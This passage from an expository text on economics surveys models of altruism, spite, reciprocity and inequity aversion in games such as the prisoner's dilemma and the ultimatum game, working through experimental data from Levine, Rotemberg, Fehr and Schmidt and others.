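Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, give an example with three people, here called Ann, Bo and Cy. Ann cares about Bo, while Bo and Cy care about each other. If all the weights are 1/2, solving the equations gives Ann an altruism weight of 2/3 on Bo's payoff and 1/3 on Cy's, although Cy does not appear in her equation.

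Examples like this suggest how to tell the two models apart. If Ann cares only about Bo's payoff, learning that Bo is fond of Cy should not affect her choices. If she cares about Bo's utility, she should become willing to give up some of her own payoff to help Cy.

### When the feedback breaks down

Pairs of equations like these don't always have a sensible solution. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects three examples of what can go wrong.

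In the first case, each player's utility is 1 plus the other's. Each would have to be one unit happier than the other, so there is no solution.

In the second case, each player's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities can be 0, or both can be 1. What the players do or receive doesn't determine which, so a couple who love each other could be happy or unhappy in the same circumstances.

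The third example has only one solution, but an absurd one. Each player's utility is their own payoff plus twice the other's utility, which gives

U₁ = −(π₁ + 2π₂)/3.

If both payoffs are 1, both utilities are −1, and if both payoffs rise to 2, both utilities fall to −2. Two people who enjoy their payoffs and love each other would thus prefer to have less. This solution is meaningless because the feedback never approaches it. Starting from payoffs of 1, the utilities go to 3, 7, 15 and so on with each round. To exclude such cases, Jamison uses the limit instead of just solving the equations.

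The feedback must therefore shrink on each round. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) studies well-behaved systems using a condition from matrix algebra called a dominant diagonal. It means that if everyone else's utility rose by one unit, each person's own utility would rise by less than one. Where people dislike each other, the condition uses the absolute values of the weights. If everyone puts the same positive weight k on each other person's utility, (n − 1)k must be below 1. Bergstrom extends the method to infinitely many people, so it can describe an endless line of generations who care about each other.

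The condition is less strict than it sounds because the modeller may first rescale people's utilities. A mother could put a weight of 2 on her son's utility while he puts a weight of 1/4 on hers. A unit of extra happiness for the son adds 2 to the mother's utility, which adds 1/2 to his, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The feedback dies out because the product of the two weights is below 1.

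### Two people who care only about each other

Powers and colleagues claim that pure altruism is logically inconsistent unless some selfishness balances it. They test a matrix of weights by applying it repeatedly, first to the material payoffs and then to the resulting utilities. They call the matrix consistent if the game has the same equilibria at every level.

Pure altruism fails this test. At the first level, players A and B each want only to maximise the other's payoff, so both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. At the second level, A adopts B's first-level goal, which was to maximise A's payoff, and B likewise adopts A's. Both are now selfish and defect. The goals keep alternating between altruistic and selfish with each further level.

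But ordinary partial altruism also fails the test. If both players have a = 1/2, applying the matrix a second time produces an altruism weight of 0.8. In the 5-3-1-0 game, the first level is an anti-coordination game, while at the second level cooperation is dominant. The weight changes because each new level mixes both players' utilities from the previous level. If each round instead starts again from the player's own payoff, as in Jamison's model, the altruism weight settles at k.

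The claim is also wrong for the simplest kind of pure altruism, where each player's utility is the other's payoff (U₁ = π₂ and U₂ = π₁). The game then has an ordinary payoff table, and both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

Simon and colleagues define each player's utility as w times their own payoff plus 1 − w times the other player's utility. If w is 0 for both, each player cares only about the other's utility, and the equations become U₁ = U₂ and U₂ = U₁. These equations don't contradict each other, but any two equal numbers satisfy them, so they don't determine which outcome either player prefers. The players are like two friends choosing a restaurant, each of whom only wants to go where the other wants to go.

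The utilities are determined as long as at least one player puts some weight on their own payoff. If w is 0 for player 1 but positive for player 2, both utilities equal π₂, so both players want what is best for player 2. If both have a tiny positive w, the weight they give each payoff depends on the ratio of their w values. With w = 0.01 for each, they weight both payoffs almost equally. If player 2's w is ten times player 1's, both players give player 2's payoff about ten times as much weight as player 1's. If both players are purely altruistic, this ratio is 0/0 and the utilities are undetermined.

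### Games with contagious feelings

Psychologists call the automatic catching of another person's emotion affective empathy, and it leads to emotional contagion. Vasquez and Weretka (2020), in *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games*, add it to game theory by letting each player's utility depend on everyone's strategies and on the utilities the other players end up with. As Ray and Vohra note, they require utilities to be bounded, so feelings cannot grow without limit. Several sets of feelings can still fit the same actions, in which case the game cannot be written as an ordinary payoff table. Vasquez and Weretka therefore propose their own solution concept. They prove that every such game has at least one equilibrium and, apart from special coincidences in the payoffs, only finitely many.

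A game is sympathetic if a player's utility rises with the others' utilities, as in unconditional friendship, and antipathetic if it falls as theirs rise, as in hostility.

In an invented example, each of two friends has a utility equal to twice the other's, but limited to the range from −1 to 1. Their utilities are then consistent if both are 1, both are −1, or both are 0, so strong friendship can make two people equally happy or equally miserable. If the players are enemies and each one's utility is minus twice the other's, within the same limits, the consistent pairs are 1 and −1, −1 and 1, or both 0. Strong hostility can therefore make one player happy and the other miserable.

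Heifetz and colleagues define an "affective equilibrium" for games in which other players' actions affect a player only through those players' utilities. It consists of an action and a utility level for each player. Each player's action must be best given the others' utility levels, and the utility levels must be consistent with the actions and with each other. Ann can therefore respond to how happy Bo seems without knowing that Cy is the reason. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, she would have to work out how Cy's choices affect Bo's happiness and, through it, her own. Heifetz and colleagues think this is too much to expect of someone who may not know that Cy exists.

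### When every equilibrium is efficient

Ray and Vohra study games in which a player's utility depends only on their own action and the other players' utilities. They prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is Pareto efficient, whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of both.

The theorem has three conditions. First, each player's utility must vary continuously with the other players' utilities. Second, for every combination of actions, the equations must have exactly one solution, and utilities must not grow without bound. Ray and Vohra call this coherence. Third, coherence must still hold among the remaining players when some players' utilities are fixed. With two players, the third condition always holds.

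The linear case shows how this can be true even of enemies. Suppose two neighbours choose how much to exercise, and exercise directly affects only the person who does it. Player 1's utility is f₁ + k₁U₂, where f₁ is the direct benefit of player 1's own choice and k₁ is the weight player 1 places on player 2's utility, U₂. Player 2's utility has the same form. In equilibrium, each chooses the amount of exercise that maximises their direct benefit. Any other pair of choices lowers these benefits by d₁ and d₂.

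If both weights are positive, such a change makes both players worse off. If both are negative, with sizes h₁ and h₂, each player might enjoy the other's loss. Player 1 gains only if h₁d₂ is greater than d₁, and player 2 gains only if h₂d₁ is greater than d₂. Both can gain only if h₁h₂ is greater than 1, and then the feedback between them grows without limit. If one weight is positive and the other negative, the player with the positive weight loses.

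Ray and Vohra's general proof for two players runs as follows.

1. Suppose that an equilibrium is inefficient, so that some other pair of actions gives at least one player a higher utility and neither a lower one.
2. Under coherence, a player gains from changing their action exactly when they would gain if the other's utility stayed fixed. At the equilibrium utilities, then, neither player would gain by switching to their action in the better pair.
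3. Now fix the actions in the better pair and draw two curves, one showing player 1's utility for each utility of player 2 and the other showing the reverse. The curves cross at the better outcome.
4. Because of step 2, and because utilities neither jump nor explode, the curves must also cross somewhere else.
5. The same actions then have two solutions, which contradicts coherence.

With more players, the curves are no longer enough, so Ray and Vohra use a longer argument that removes players from the game step by step.

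The prisoner's dilemma has an inefficient equilibrium, so it cannot meet these conditions. Intuitively, this is because a defector takes money directly from the other player, whether or not they care about each other's utility. With k = 0.2 in the 5-3-1-0 game, both players defect and get a utility of 1.25 each, although mutual cooperation would give them 3.75 each.

A prisoner's dilemma can still be written so that each player's utility depends only on their own action and the other's utility. Ray and Vohra use payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Let a defector's utility be 6 minus twice the other's and a cooperator's be 9 minus twice the other's. Two cooperators then get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. These formulas reproduce the whole table, but they assume that the players hate each other so much that a small change in one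 player's utility sets off ever larger changes in both. Ray and Vohra prevent this by cutting the formulas off, but a defector's utility then jumps from 0 to 3 as the other's utility passes 3. They prove that every way of writing the game in this form violates either coherence or continuity.

Ray and Vohra also use an example from Bergstrom to show what happens without coherence. Hatfield and McCoy each choose how much whiskey to drink, between 0 and 1. Each one's utility is the amount he drinks minus twice the other's utility. Solving the two equations shows that Hatfield's utility equals two-thirds of McCoy's whiskey minus one-third of his own, and McCoy's is symmetric. Both therefore drink nothing and get 0, although both would get 1/3 if each drank the maximum.

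Efficiency can also fail when people share a limited resource, even if the feedback is well behaved. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, two people divide a fixed amount of a good and cannot trade or make gifts. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their own share plus a weight times the other's utility. If one person has 90% and both weights are 1/2, both would be better off if that person had only two-thirds. Because one person's consumption limits the other's, they affect each other directly as well as through their feelings.

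Ray and Vohra do not claim that games meeting their conditions are common. In the standard experiments, players' choices directly change how much money others receive, so the theorem gives no reason to expect efficient outcomes there.

### Understanding how the other player sees the game

Cognitive empathy means understanding what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily feeling it too. A good poker player may understand the other players well and still enjoy taking their money. Ray and Vohra report that Vasquez and Weretka distinguish affective empathy from cognitive empathy, which works through other people's intentions and beliefs. They connect cognitive empathy with the psychological games that Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced in 1989, in which utility depends on players' beliefs as well as their actions.

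Grohn, Huck and Valasek (2014), in *A note on empathy in games*, observe that empathy was prominent in the work of David Hume and Adam Smith but never became established in economic theory. They incorporate findings from psychology into a standard utility model and show that beliefs and utility can interact through empathy.

Psychologists distinguish two ways of taking someone's perspective. People can imagine how they would feel in the other person's place, or how that person feels. The two can lead to different predictions about what the other player will do, and so to different choices, even when the players care equally about each other.

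In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a player with an altruism weight of 1/2 should cooperate only if they think the other player has at least a 2/3 chance of cooperating. Suppose the other player is selfish and will defect. If the first player imagines being in the other's place but keeps their own generous feelings, they may expect cooperation and cooperate themselves. If they correctly imagine how the other player sees the game, they will expect defection and defect. Here, better understanding reduces cooperation even though the altruism weight stays the same.

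The effect is the opposite in the 5-3-1-0 game, where realising that the other player will defect leads a player with the same weight to cooperate. Experimenters who encourage empathy by asking participants to take another person's perspective may therefore change what participants expect that person to do as well as how much they care about them.

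## A weight that depends on how the other player behaves

A fixed weight makes a person equally generous, or equally spiteful, toward everyone they meet. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, argues that people instead give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and that they do more of both when it costs less. The same person's weight can therefore be positive in one encounter and negative in the next.

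### What rejected offers reveal

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game keeps $8 and offers $2. Accepting gives the responder a utility of 2 + 8a, where a is the weight they put on the proposer's payoff, and rejecting gives 0. A responder with a positive weight should accept, because they gain $2 and also like the proposer having $8. Rejecting makes sense only if a is below −1/4.

A fixed negative weight can explain one rejection, but not why rejections depend on what else the proposer could have done. In an experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, proposers chose between two splits, one of which was always 8 for themselves and 2 for the responder. Responders stated in advance how they would answer each offer. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* (Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad, 2006) gives the results for 45 pairs.

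| Alternative to the 8/2 split | Proposers who chose 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 14 | 20 |
| 2/8 | 33 | 12 |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 45 | 8 |
| 10/0 | 45 | 4 |

A responder with a fixed weight would reject the 8/2 split in all four games or in none, because the money at stake is the same in each. But at least 16 of the 45 responders rejected it when the proposer could have split the money evenly and accepted it when the alternative was to offer nothing.

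### Levine's types

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, keeps the linear rule but lets the weight depend on both players' characters. Each player i has a type aᵢ between −1 and 1. The weight that player i puts on player j's payoff is

(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures reciprocity. The weight is fixed at aᵢ when λ = 0 and is the average of the two players' types when λ = 1.

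Players know their own type and how common each type is, but not the type of the person they face. They use their best estimate of aⱼ and revise it when they see what the other player does. A greedy demand suggests a spiteful proposer, so it lowers the weight the responder puts on the proposer's payoff and makes rejection more likely. Proposers take this into account when deciding how much to demand.

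This explains much of the pattern in the table above. Only 14 proposers chose 8/2 when an even split was available, so that choice revealed a lot about them, but it revealed nothing when the alternative was 10/0, because everyone chose 8/2. The model doesn't explain why twice as many responders rejected 8/2 when the proposer had no real choice as when the alternative was 10/0, although the difference is only four people.

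### Recovering the types from two games

Levine estimated the types from ultimatum games that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. He used only the last of ten rounds, when players had experience, and sorted the 130 demands into three groups.

| Proposer's demand out of $10 | Share of proposers | Share of demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 28% | 100% |
| About $6 | 52% | 82% |
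| About $7 or more | 20% | 65% |

Levine assumed three types, each making one of these demands, so 28% of people are altruistic, 52% normal and 20% spiteful. Responders come from the same population. About 80% of them accept a $6 demand, which fits if only the spiteful reject it. The 65% who accept a $7 demand could be all of the altruists and about 71% of the normal types. Normal types would split this way only if they were indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Accepting gives them $3 and the proposer $7, so their weight on someone who demands $7 must be −3/7.

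If weights were fixed, normal types would also apply this weight of −3/7 to others when they were proposers. A $7 demand would then be worth 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = 3.71 to them, and a $6 demand only 0.8 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = 3.43. They would therefore demand $7, which contradicts the assumption that normal types demand $6. Levine concludes that fixed weights are inconsistent with the data, and reports that the other distributions of fixed weights he tried also failed.

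Reciprocity removes the contradiction. Normal types can be mildly spiteful in general and still reject a $7 demand, because they infer from the demand that the proposer is spiteful. The ultimatum data place the normal type between −0.30 and −0.10, the spiteful type below −0.73, and λ between 0.22 and 0.58. Levine chose −0.22, −0.9 and 0.45 from these ranges. The data barely constrain the altruists' type, which could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

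To find the altruists' type, Levine used a centipede game studied by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey. Two players take turns choosing whether to take 80% of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot. At the fourth and last move, player 2 can take $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass, which gives player 2 $1.60 and player 1 $6.40. Passing costs player 2 $1.60 and gives player 1 $5.60 more, which is worthwhile if player 2 puts a weight of at least 2/7 on player 1's payoff. Of the players who reached this move, 18% passed. That is less than the share of altruists in the population, so Levine inferred that altruists are indifferent between taking and passing and have a type of 2/7, or about 0.29.

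These values imply the following weights.

| | Toward an altruist | Toward a normal type | Toward a spiteful type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (0.29) | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Normal (−0.22) | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Spiteful (−0.9) | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

### How well the types predict other choices

Levine could test the model on the earlier moves in the centipede game because he had no parameters left to adjust. He measured how much players lost by not making the choices that were best for them under the model, given how others actually played. The average loss was about 1.5 cents per player per game, compared with 14.5 cents under the assumption that everyone is selfish.

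Levine also applied the types to public goods games by Mark Isaac and James Walker, which had groups of four or ten and two rates of return. With the three types, the model predicts that people contribute 0% of their tokens in both low-return games and 28% in both high-return games. They actually contributed 0% and 7% with low returns, and 29% and 24% with high returns. The predictions match the totals well, but most contributors gave only some of their tokens, while the model predicts that each person gives all or nothing. The groups also stayed together for several rounds, so players may have had selfish reasons to contribute.

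In a market experiment, nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them, and the price quickly rose to $9.95 or $10, as it would with selfish buyers. The model is consistent with this result even if many buyers are altruistic or spiteful. If one buyer bids low, another buys the object instead, so the low bid hardly affects how much others get in total.

The model fits other games less well. No type's weight on the other player's payoff reaches 1, so the model predicts that no dictator gives anything away. Levine also cites a public goods experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues in which players could hurt each other but rarely did, although the model treats a fifth of people as extremely spiteful.

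The prisoner's dilemma is another problem for Levine's model. In Gächter and colleagues' game with payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 20, cooperation requires a weight of at least 0.3. The highest weight in Levine's population is 0.29, so the model predicts that everyone will defect, but at least 38% of players in each sample cooperated. Unlike the players Levine studied, those in the samples had not played earlier rounds with feedback, but inexperience is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

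Even in the ultimatum game, the model allows more than one outcome. With the same types and λ, every proposer can also demand $7 in one equilibrium and $8 in another.

### Rotemberg's objection

Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objects that the people in Levine's model are too nasty. He calculates that 72% of them would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 20% would pay more than 95 cents. He argues that such people would commit massive amounts of vandalism, given how limited law enforcement is.

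These figures are somewhat too high. Levine's formula also depends on the stranger's type, and for a stranger of average type, normal people would pay up to 22 cents and spiteful people up to 69 cents. But the objection still holds. Rotemberg cites experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which 73% of subjects gave up 100 units so that someone else could gain 400. That choice requires a weight of at least 1/4, but even Levine's altruists put a weight of only about 0.13 on an average stranger.

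Rotemberg proposes that most people are mildly altruistic until someone makes them angry. Each person expects a minimum level of altruism from others and assumes others meet it unless their actions prove otherwise. If someone's action does, the weight on that person's payoff drops sharply, to −1 in his main example.

A responder with a normal weight of 0.1 is offered $4 out of $10. If the offer is consistent with acceptable altruism, accepting is worth 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6. If it proves that the proposer is too selfish, accepting is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and the responder rejects. An angry responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an even split, since both are worth 0, and Rotemberg assumes that they accept. The changing weight accounts for rejections without making people hostile to strangers who have done nothing to them.

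However, Rotemberg's model does not easily explain very low offers. In studies he cites, responders accepted offers of nothing about a third of the time. A proposer who offers nothing would expect to earn $3.33, while an even split would earn $5 for certain. If proposers are indifferent to risk, only a spiteful one would offer nothing, and every responder in the model would reject an offer from a spiteful proposer. Rotemberg can match most of the acceptance rates only by assuming that proposers enjoy taking risks, and he acknowledges that the evidence on small gambles is mixed. He also attributes giving in the dictator game to a fear of being found out, since a mild altruist would otherwise keep everything.

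### A theorem about variable weights

Levine and Rotemberg simply assume that players add a weighted payoff to their own. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, derive this form from more basic assumptions. They start from how a player ranks their own strategies, including mixed ones that randomise, when the opponent's strategy is given. In words, the assumptions are:

- The player can rank all of their strategies consistently, and the ranking has no sudden jumps.
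- If the player prefers one strategy to another, they still prefer it after mixing both with the same third strategy in the same proportions.
- Each player ranks gambles over their own material outcomes by expected utility.
- If two strategies give the opponent the same material utility, the player prefers whichever gives them more themselves.

It follows that a player ranks their strategies by their own material utility plus a weight times the opponent's material utility. For a given strategy of the opponent, each of the player's strategies determines both players' material utilities, and the ranking depends only on these two numbers. The assumption about mixing makes the trade-off between them constant, so a single weight describes it. The weight can change with the opponent's strategy.

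Segal and Sobel then assume that players rank their opponent's strategies by how nice they are. For instance, a strategy could be nicer if it lets the player earn more. They also assume reciprocal altruism, which means roughly that if a player is indifferent between two strategies and the opponent's behaviour becomes nicer while the payoffs stay the same, the player will prefer the strategy that is better for the opponent. Together with some technical conditions, this implies that the weight is higher exactly when the opponent's strategy is nicer.

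In the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma, suppose players put a weight of 0.7 on a cooperator's payoff and 0 on a defector's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5.1, 5.1 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The best reply to cooperation is now cooperation (5.1 beats 5), and the best reply to defection is defection (1 beats 0). The result is a coordination game, which no fixed positive weight could produce from these payoffs. It fits Gächter and colleagues' finding that players who expected cooperation were more likely to cooperate.

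This table differs slightly from an ordinary transformed game because the weight may change again when the opponent randomises. Segal and Sobel show this with two people planning a dinner. The cook brings beef or pheasant, and the other person brings red or white wine. The cook's payoff is listed first.

| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 15, 30 | 9, 10 |
| Pheasant | 20, 20 | 10, 20 |

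A selfish cook always brings pheasant. If the guest brings red wine, which the cook prefers, and the cook's weight on the guest's payoff rises above 1/2, the cook brings beef to please the guest. If the guest brings white wine and the weight falls below −1/10, the cook brings beef to spite the guest. But if the guest tosses a coin to choose the wine, the weight may be 0, and pheasant is best. In an ordinary game, a strategy that is the best reply to both wines is also the best reply to a coin toss between them.

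### Letting the weight follow an emotional state

The theorem does not say how large the weight is or how quickly it changes. Cox and colleagues estimate this for players who move second and have seen what the other player did. They call the weight an emotional state. It rises when the first mover leaves the second mover better off than some neutral payoff, and it falls when the first mover leaves them worse off. It also depends on status, such as whether a player earned their role, and varies randomly between people. The second mover maximises

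U = [π(own)ᶜ + a × π(other)ᶜ]/c,

where c is at most 1 and not 0. At c = 1 this is the linear rule. At lower values, an altruist cares more about the other player's payoff when the other player has less.

One of their six data sets comes from a duopoly experiment by Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann, in which one firm chose its output and the other then responded. If the first firm produces 12 units, the second earns most by producing 6, which gives the first firm a profit of 72 and the second 36. Producing 7 instead lowers the second firm's profit by 1 and the first firm's by 12. Second movers produced more than the selfish best reply in 125 of 220 cases and less in only 21. In the fitted model, the average weight is about 0.14 when the first firm produces 4 and about −0.42 when it produces 12. Removing reciprocity makes the fit much worse.

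In a 2005 draft, Cox and colleagues also fitted the model to Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's ultimatum games. It reproduced the acceptance rates almost exactly, apart from one rejection that they treated as a mistake. The close fit is weak evidence for the model because they used eight parameters, including a separate neutral payoff for each game, to fit eight acceptance rates. The estimated neutral payoffs are more informative. The estimate was 2.5 when the proposer could have split the money evenly and 1.3 when the alternative was 10/0, a statistically significant difference.

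The evidence on status is uneven. Among dictators with $10, 22 of 28 gave nothing when they had earned the money in a quiz, compared with 6 of 26 when they had not. In an ultimatum game, Cox and colleagues estimated that the neutral offer fell from $3.51 to $0.41 when proposers had earned their role. But responders rejected only 2 of 24 offers when roles were random and none of 24 when proposers had earned them, so the estimated drop depends on two people.

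The result for the moonlighting game is also weak. In this game, the first mover can give or take money, and the second can reward or punish. Cox and colleagues moved three unusual observations to fit the model, and the effect of reciprocity was still not significant at the usual 5% level.

### Beliefs about intentions

In Rabin's model, a player's utility depends on both what the other player does and why. Player 1's utility is their own material payoff plus K × (1 + k), where K is how kind player 1 believes player 2 is being, and k is how kind player 1 is to player 2. Both are negative for unkindness. A player's kindness depends on the effect they expect their action to have, so K depends on what player 1 believes player 2 expects player 1 to do. A fairness equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which both players maximise this utility and all of these beliefs are correct.

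Rabin's example is a couple who want to go out together, although player 1 prefers opera and player 2 prefers boxing. Suppose player 2 goes to the boxing. If player 2 expects player 1 to be there, player 2 is not being unkind, and player 1 should go too. But if player 2 expects player 1 to be at the opera, player 2 is giving up their evening together just to spoil player 1's night, and player 1 may then prefer to stay at the opera out of spite. Player 1's best reply to the same action therefore depends on what player 2 expects, which neither an ordinary payoff table nor Segal and Sobel's weights can represent.

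When material stakes are small, fairness equilibria are roughly the outcomes in which both players help each other as much as they can or both hurt each other as much as they can. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When stakes are large, fairness equilibria are roughly the same as Nash equilibria. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2005) develops a related model that applies to a wide range of experiments, including ultimatum games and markets. Rotemberg points out that this model can produce even splits in the ultimatum game, but only if players care only about reciprocity.

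### The price of a flexible weight

A person's choices can contradict a fixed weight because the same weight has to fit all of them. If the weight can instead take any value for each of the opponent's strategies, some weight will justify either row of a two-by-two game against either column, as long as the choice of row affects the other player's payoff. The model then rules out behaviour only if the modeller specifies in advance which actions are kind and how strongly people respond to them.

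Choices alone often can't show why a player made them. A responder who rejects an offer of $3 may be spiteful, may think the proposer is, or may feel entitled to $4. In games with reciprocity, Cox and colleagues could not separate players' general goodwill from the payoff those players regard as neutral, because more goodwill has the same effect on choices as a lower neutral payoff. They suggest asking people who do not yet know their role what a second mover can reasonably expect.

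Levine suggests giving people the responder's choice without a proposer. For example, they could choose either $3 for themselves and $7 for a stranger, or nothing for both. Spiteful types should still choose nothing, but normal types should now take the money, because nobody has made a greedy demand. A referee of his paper proposed telling proposers how the responder had behaved in an earlier dictator game. If the model is right, responders who were ungenerous in that game should receive worse offers in the ultimatum game.

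## Rival accounts based on unequal payoffs and on the act of giving

Under inequity aversion, the weight on the other player's payoff can also change, but according to who has more money, not how anyone has behaved. A person might give to a poorer stranger and pay to hurt a richer one, although neither stranger has done anything. Warm glow can explain giving or cooperation without any such weight, because the player enjoys the act whatever it does for the other person.

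### Disliking unequal payoffs

People turn down money in the ultimatum game when the split is unfair, but in competitive markets they accept extremely unequal outcomes. In public goods games, most people end up contributing nothing, unless they can punish those who don't contribute. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, argue that a single motive can explain all of this if some people have it and the rest are selfish. With two players, their utility function is

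U = π(own) − α × max(π(other) − π(own), 0) − β × max(π(own) − π(other), 0).

A player who is behind loses α units of utility for every dollar of the gap, and a player who is ahead loses β. With more than two players, each player compares their payoff with each of the others' and loses the average of these amounts. Gaps between other people don't affect that player's utility.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. At β = 1/2, a player who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. At β = 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which seems implausible. There is no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will pay $1 to reduce the other player's payoff by anything over $1.25.

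Rearranging the formula shows how it relates to an altruism weight.

Ahead: U = (1 − β) × π(own) + β × π(other)

Behind: U = (1 + α) × π(own) − α × π(other)

Dividing the weight on the other player's payoff by the weight on the player's own payoff gives an altruism weight of β/(1 − β) when the player is ahead and −α/(1 + α) when the player is behind. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.6 has a weight of 1.5 toward a poorer player and −0.5 toward a richer one.

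In the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn the same, so each has a utility of 3. Defecting on a cooperator earns 5 and puts the defector 5 ahead, for a utility of 5 − 5β, so cooperation is a best reply to cooperation when β is at least 0.4. Cooperating with a defector earns nothing and leaves the player 5 behind, for a utility of −5α, while defecting gives 1, so defection is always the best reply to defection. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the transformed game is as follows.

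| Utilities at α = 1, β = 0.6 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −5 | 1, 1 |

Like reciprocity, inequity aversion can turn the dilemma into a coordination game. A player with these values should cooperate only if they think the chance that the other player will cooperate is at least 6/7, because cooperating alone is so unpleasant.

### How the same people can seem fair and selfish

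If a proposer keeps $8 and offers $2, accepting gives the responder a utility of 2 − 6α. Responders with α above 1/3 prefer to reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. In general, a responder accepts any share above α/(1 + 2α), which is always less than half. Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β to match what people do in the ultimatum game. Because β cannot exceed α, their figures imply four types.

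| Share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

Even the selfish proposers in the first row offer a third of the money. If there is $10 to divide, 90% of responders accept an offer of $3.33, so the proposer expects to earn $6. Everyone accepts $4.44, but that leaves the proposer only $5.56.

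The same people behave selfishly in the market experiment where nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them. Suppose the highest of the other bids is $9. A buyer with α = 1 and β = 0.6 who bids less gets nothing, while the seller gets $9 and the winning buyer $1, so the losing buyer's utility is about −1.11. If this buyer bid $9.01 instead, they would earn 99 cents and be less far behind the seller, and their utility would be about −0.43. No single buyer can stop the seller from getting far ahead, so even a buyer who dislikes inequality does better by winning. The price rises to $10 regardless of how many buyers are inequity averse.

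Competition between responders has a similar effect. If several responders can accept a proposer's offer, and one is selfish and accepts anything, the others gain nothing by refusing. With five responders drawn from the distribution above, the chance that at least one has α = 0 is 83%. By the final round of an experiment of this kind by Werner Güth, Nadège Marchand and Jean-Louis Rullière, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero.

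In public goods games, a few selfish people can stop everyone else from contributing. In a group of four where each token contributed returns half a token to every member, a player with β below 1/2 contributes nothing. If the others know the group includes such a player, they contribute nothing either, because contributing would leave them with less than that player. Only 2.6% of groups drawn from the distribution would have no such player. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the last round.

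Punishment reverses this. Contributors who earn less than a free rider can pay a small amount to take a larger amount away from the free rider, and those with a high α are willing to do so. One such contributor may be enough to make contributing worthwhile for three selfish people. With the same distribution, about 61% of groups of four could sustain full contributions in an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In the final round of that experiment, about 80% of subjects contributed everything.

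### Where inequity aversion fits less well

Fehr and Schmidt's distribution does less well in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Only 40% of people have a β above 0.4, and even the less envious of these need to be 6/7 sure that the other player will cooperate. If everyone knew the distribution, nobody would cooperate. But many players cooperated in Gächter and colleagues' game, which had almost the same relative payoffs. The model can explain this only if the players were far too optimistic about each other. Fehr and Schmidt think that beliefs matter a lot, and suggest that beliefs are why people cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when it is called the "community game" than when it is called the "Wall Street game".

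The model does better when one player moves first and the other sees that choice before moving. A second mover with β = 0.6 cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection. If 40% of second movers do this, a selfish first mover cooperates, because cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and defecting has a payoff of 1. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously. Second movers often returned cooperation but hardly ever cooperated with a defector, whereas someone with a fixed altruism weight between 1/4 and 2/3 would defect on a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

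However, the model's explanation for the first movers is odd, because it has the selfish ones cooperating and the fair-minded ones defecting. A first mover with α = 1 has an expected utility of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.8 from cooperating, and therefore defects.

In the dictator game, the formula implies that dictators with β above 1/2 give half and those with β below 1/2 give nothing, but in one experiment about 60% gave something in between. As with the linear altruism rule, the usual solution is to replace the straight line with a curve, so that each extra dollar of advantage bothers people more than the one before.

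A harder problem is that the formula depends only on final payoffs, so it predicts that responders will reject an 8/2 split equally often whatever else the proposer could have offered. In fact, rejection rates vary with the alternatives. Fehr and Schmidt reply that α and β may partly reflect how people judge intentions, since a greedy proposer usually causes inequality. But if so, α should be lower when the proposer had no choice, and it can't be carried unchanged from one game to another.

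### Comparing oneself with the average

Axel Ockenfels and Gary Bolton developed a similar model independently. In *ERC* (2000), whose title stands for equity, reciprocity and competition, they argue that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, and that this explains results from ultimatum games, dictator games, prisoner's dilemmas and markets. The utility function is

U = u(π(own), share),

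where share is the player's payoff divided by the total payoff of all N players, or 1/N if the total is zero. For any given share, a player never prefers less money. For any given amount of money, a player likes an equal share of 1/N best, and each further step away from it hurts more than the last.

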